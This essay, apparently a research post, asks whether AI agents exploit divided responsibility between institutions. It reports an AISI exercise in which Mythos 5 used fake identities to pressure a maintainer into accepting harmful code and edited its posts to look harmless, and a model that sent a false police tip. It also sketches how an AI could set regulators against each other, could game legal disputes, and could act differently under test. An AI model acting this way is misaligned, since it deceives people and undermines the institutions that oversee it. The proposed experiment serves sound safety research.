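The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had left the agents' internet connection open on purpose. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

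In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer rejected the code.

This agent planned around a human defender, which the Hugging Face agents rarely did. Its target also looks a little like a seam, because many companies may rely on public software without checking it themselves. But the agent approached the person whose job was to check the code, because it needed that person's approval. AISI says the agent was trying to complete its exercise, and can't tell when it understood that the people were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe they could not succeed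 by permitted means, but other agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed.

#### Open doors and training

No published evidence shows a model choosing a target because responsibility for it was divided. The models seem to have pursued their tasks using whatever openings they found.

Even so, training could turn this habit into something like a search for seams. Training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, much as the spy service repeats only the attacks that go unanswered. If cheating goes unpunished most often where one team's checks end and another's begin, a model may learn to cheat there even if it never reasons about why those places are weak. OpenAI's finding that training had reinforced complex cheating makes this plausible, but it doesn't show that the cheating clustered at boundaries between teams.

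### Setting institutions against each other

An AI might be able to create a seam instead of finding one. Suppose two agencies are investigating the same AI system. The system tells the cyber agency that the data-protection authority has asked for the records to stay confidential, and tells the data-protection authority that the cyber agency is already handling the matter. Each agency now has a reason to wait. Danske Bank's staff did something similar, perhaps in good faith, when they reassured the Danish supervisor by citing Estonia's apparent satisfaction.

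Language models are well suited to exploiting the seams between institutions because they can write convincing letters to many offices at once. Mythos 5 invented reviewers, and another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. These cases show that models can simulate outside support and mislead a public authority, but neither model was trying to make two institutions distrust each other.

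Legal disputes could have the same effect. Sadler and Sherburn imagine an AI that saves up legal flaws and exploits them when a regulator most needs to act, for example to invalidate part of an AI safety law. *Human Indignity* suggests that an AI could swamp opponents with frivolous lawsuits. Even a bad case about which agency has jurisdiction may make the agencies hesitate until a court dismisses it.

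Institutions can protect themselves from the simplest version of this strategy by confirming messages with each other directly. Direct confirmation wouldn't always be enough, since the Estonian supervisor itself told the Danes that it had found no significant breaches. But it would at least force the AI to deceive both institutions separately and keep its stories consistent.

### An experiment that could decide the question

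We can't tell from the three incidents whether an agent takes any opening or looks for divided responsibility, because the incidents differed in too many ways. An experiment could vary only whether responsibility is divided.

Researchers could put an agent in a simulated company with no internet access and give it a task that it can't finish by permitted means. Two off-limits databases contain what it needs, and they are equally useful, easy to break into and likely to raise an alarm. According to the staff handbook, one named team answers alarms from the first database and can cut off access. Two named teams are responsible for the second, and each is supposed to act only if the other hasn't.

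As in Choi and colleagues' card game, the researchers would swap the arrangement in half of the runs. An agent that always picked the first database would then choose the divided one 50% of the time. A rate well above 50% among agents that broke the rules would suggest that ownership affected their choice.

Two checks would make the result easier to interpret. In some runs, the handbook could say that the two teams share an on-call rota and respond as fast as the single team. If agents still preferred the divided database, something other than a weak response must explain the preference, perhaps the longer description. The researchers should also ask fresh copies of the model which alarm would get the slower response. If the copies can't identify it, a rate near 50% may only mean that the model didn't recognise the seam.

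The same set-up could test for two of the four signs of deliberate choice. The researchers could make the divided database slower to break into and see how much extra work an agent accepts. They could also put one team in charge halfway through and see whether the agent switches.

The experiment would need roughly 2,400 runs. Distinguishing a true rate of 60% from 50% takes about 200 runs in which the agent breaks the rules, and agents did so in about 8% of AISI's runs. That many runs is a lot for a small research group but not for a developer, given that Anthropic reviewed 141,006.

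METR has called for investigators to ask how agents would have behaved in different circumstances, according to The Decoder. It couldn't do this for the Hugging Face attack, because the question was outside the agreed scope and it had no access to the main model. OpenAI has since built a test that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. Researchers would therefore have to run the two-database experiment both under the conditions in which a model will work and with its safeguards removed.

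A model might also recognise the experiment and behave better than usual. Its written reasoning can't rule this out, since that reasoning may not reflect what drives its choices. A clear preference for the divided database would still be informative, because a model trying to look harmless would have little reason to show one. If the model chose the divided database about 50% of the time, the result would be harder to trust, because it could be hiding a preference.
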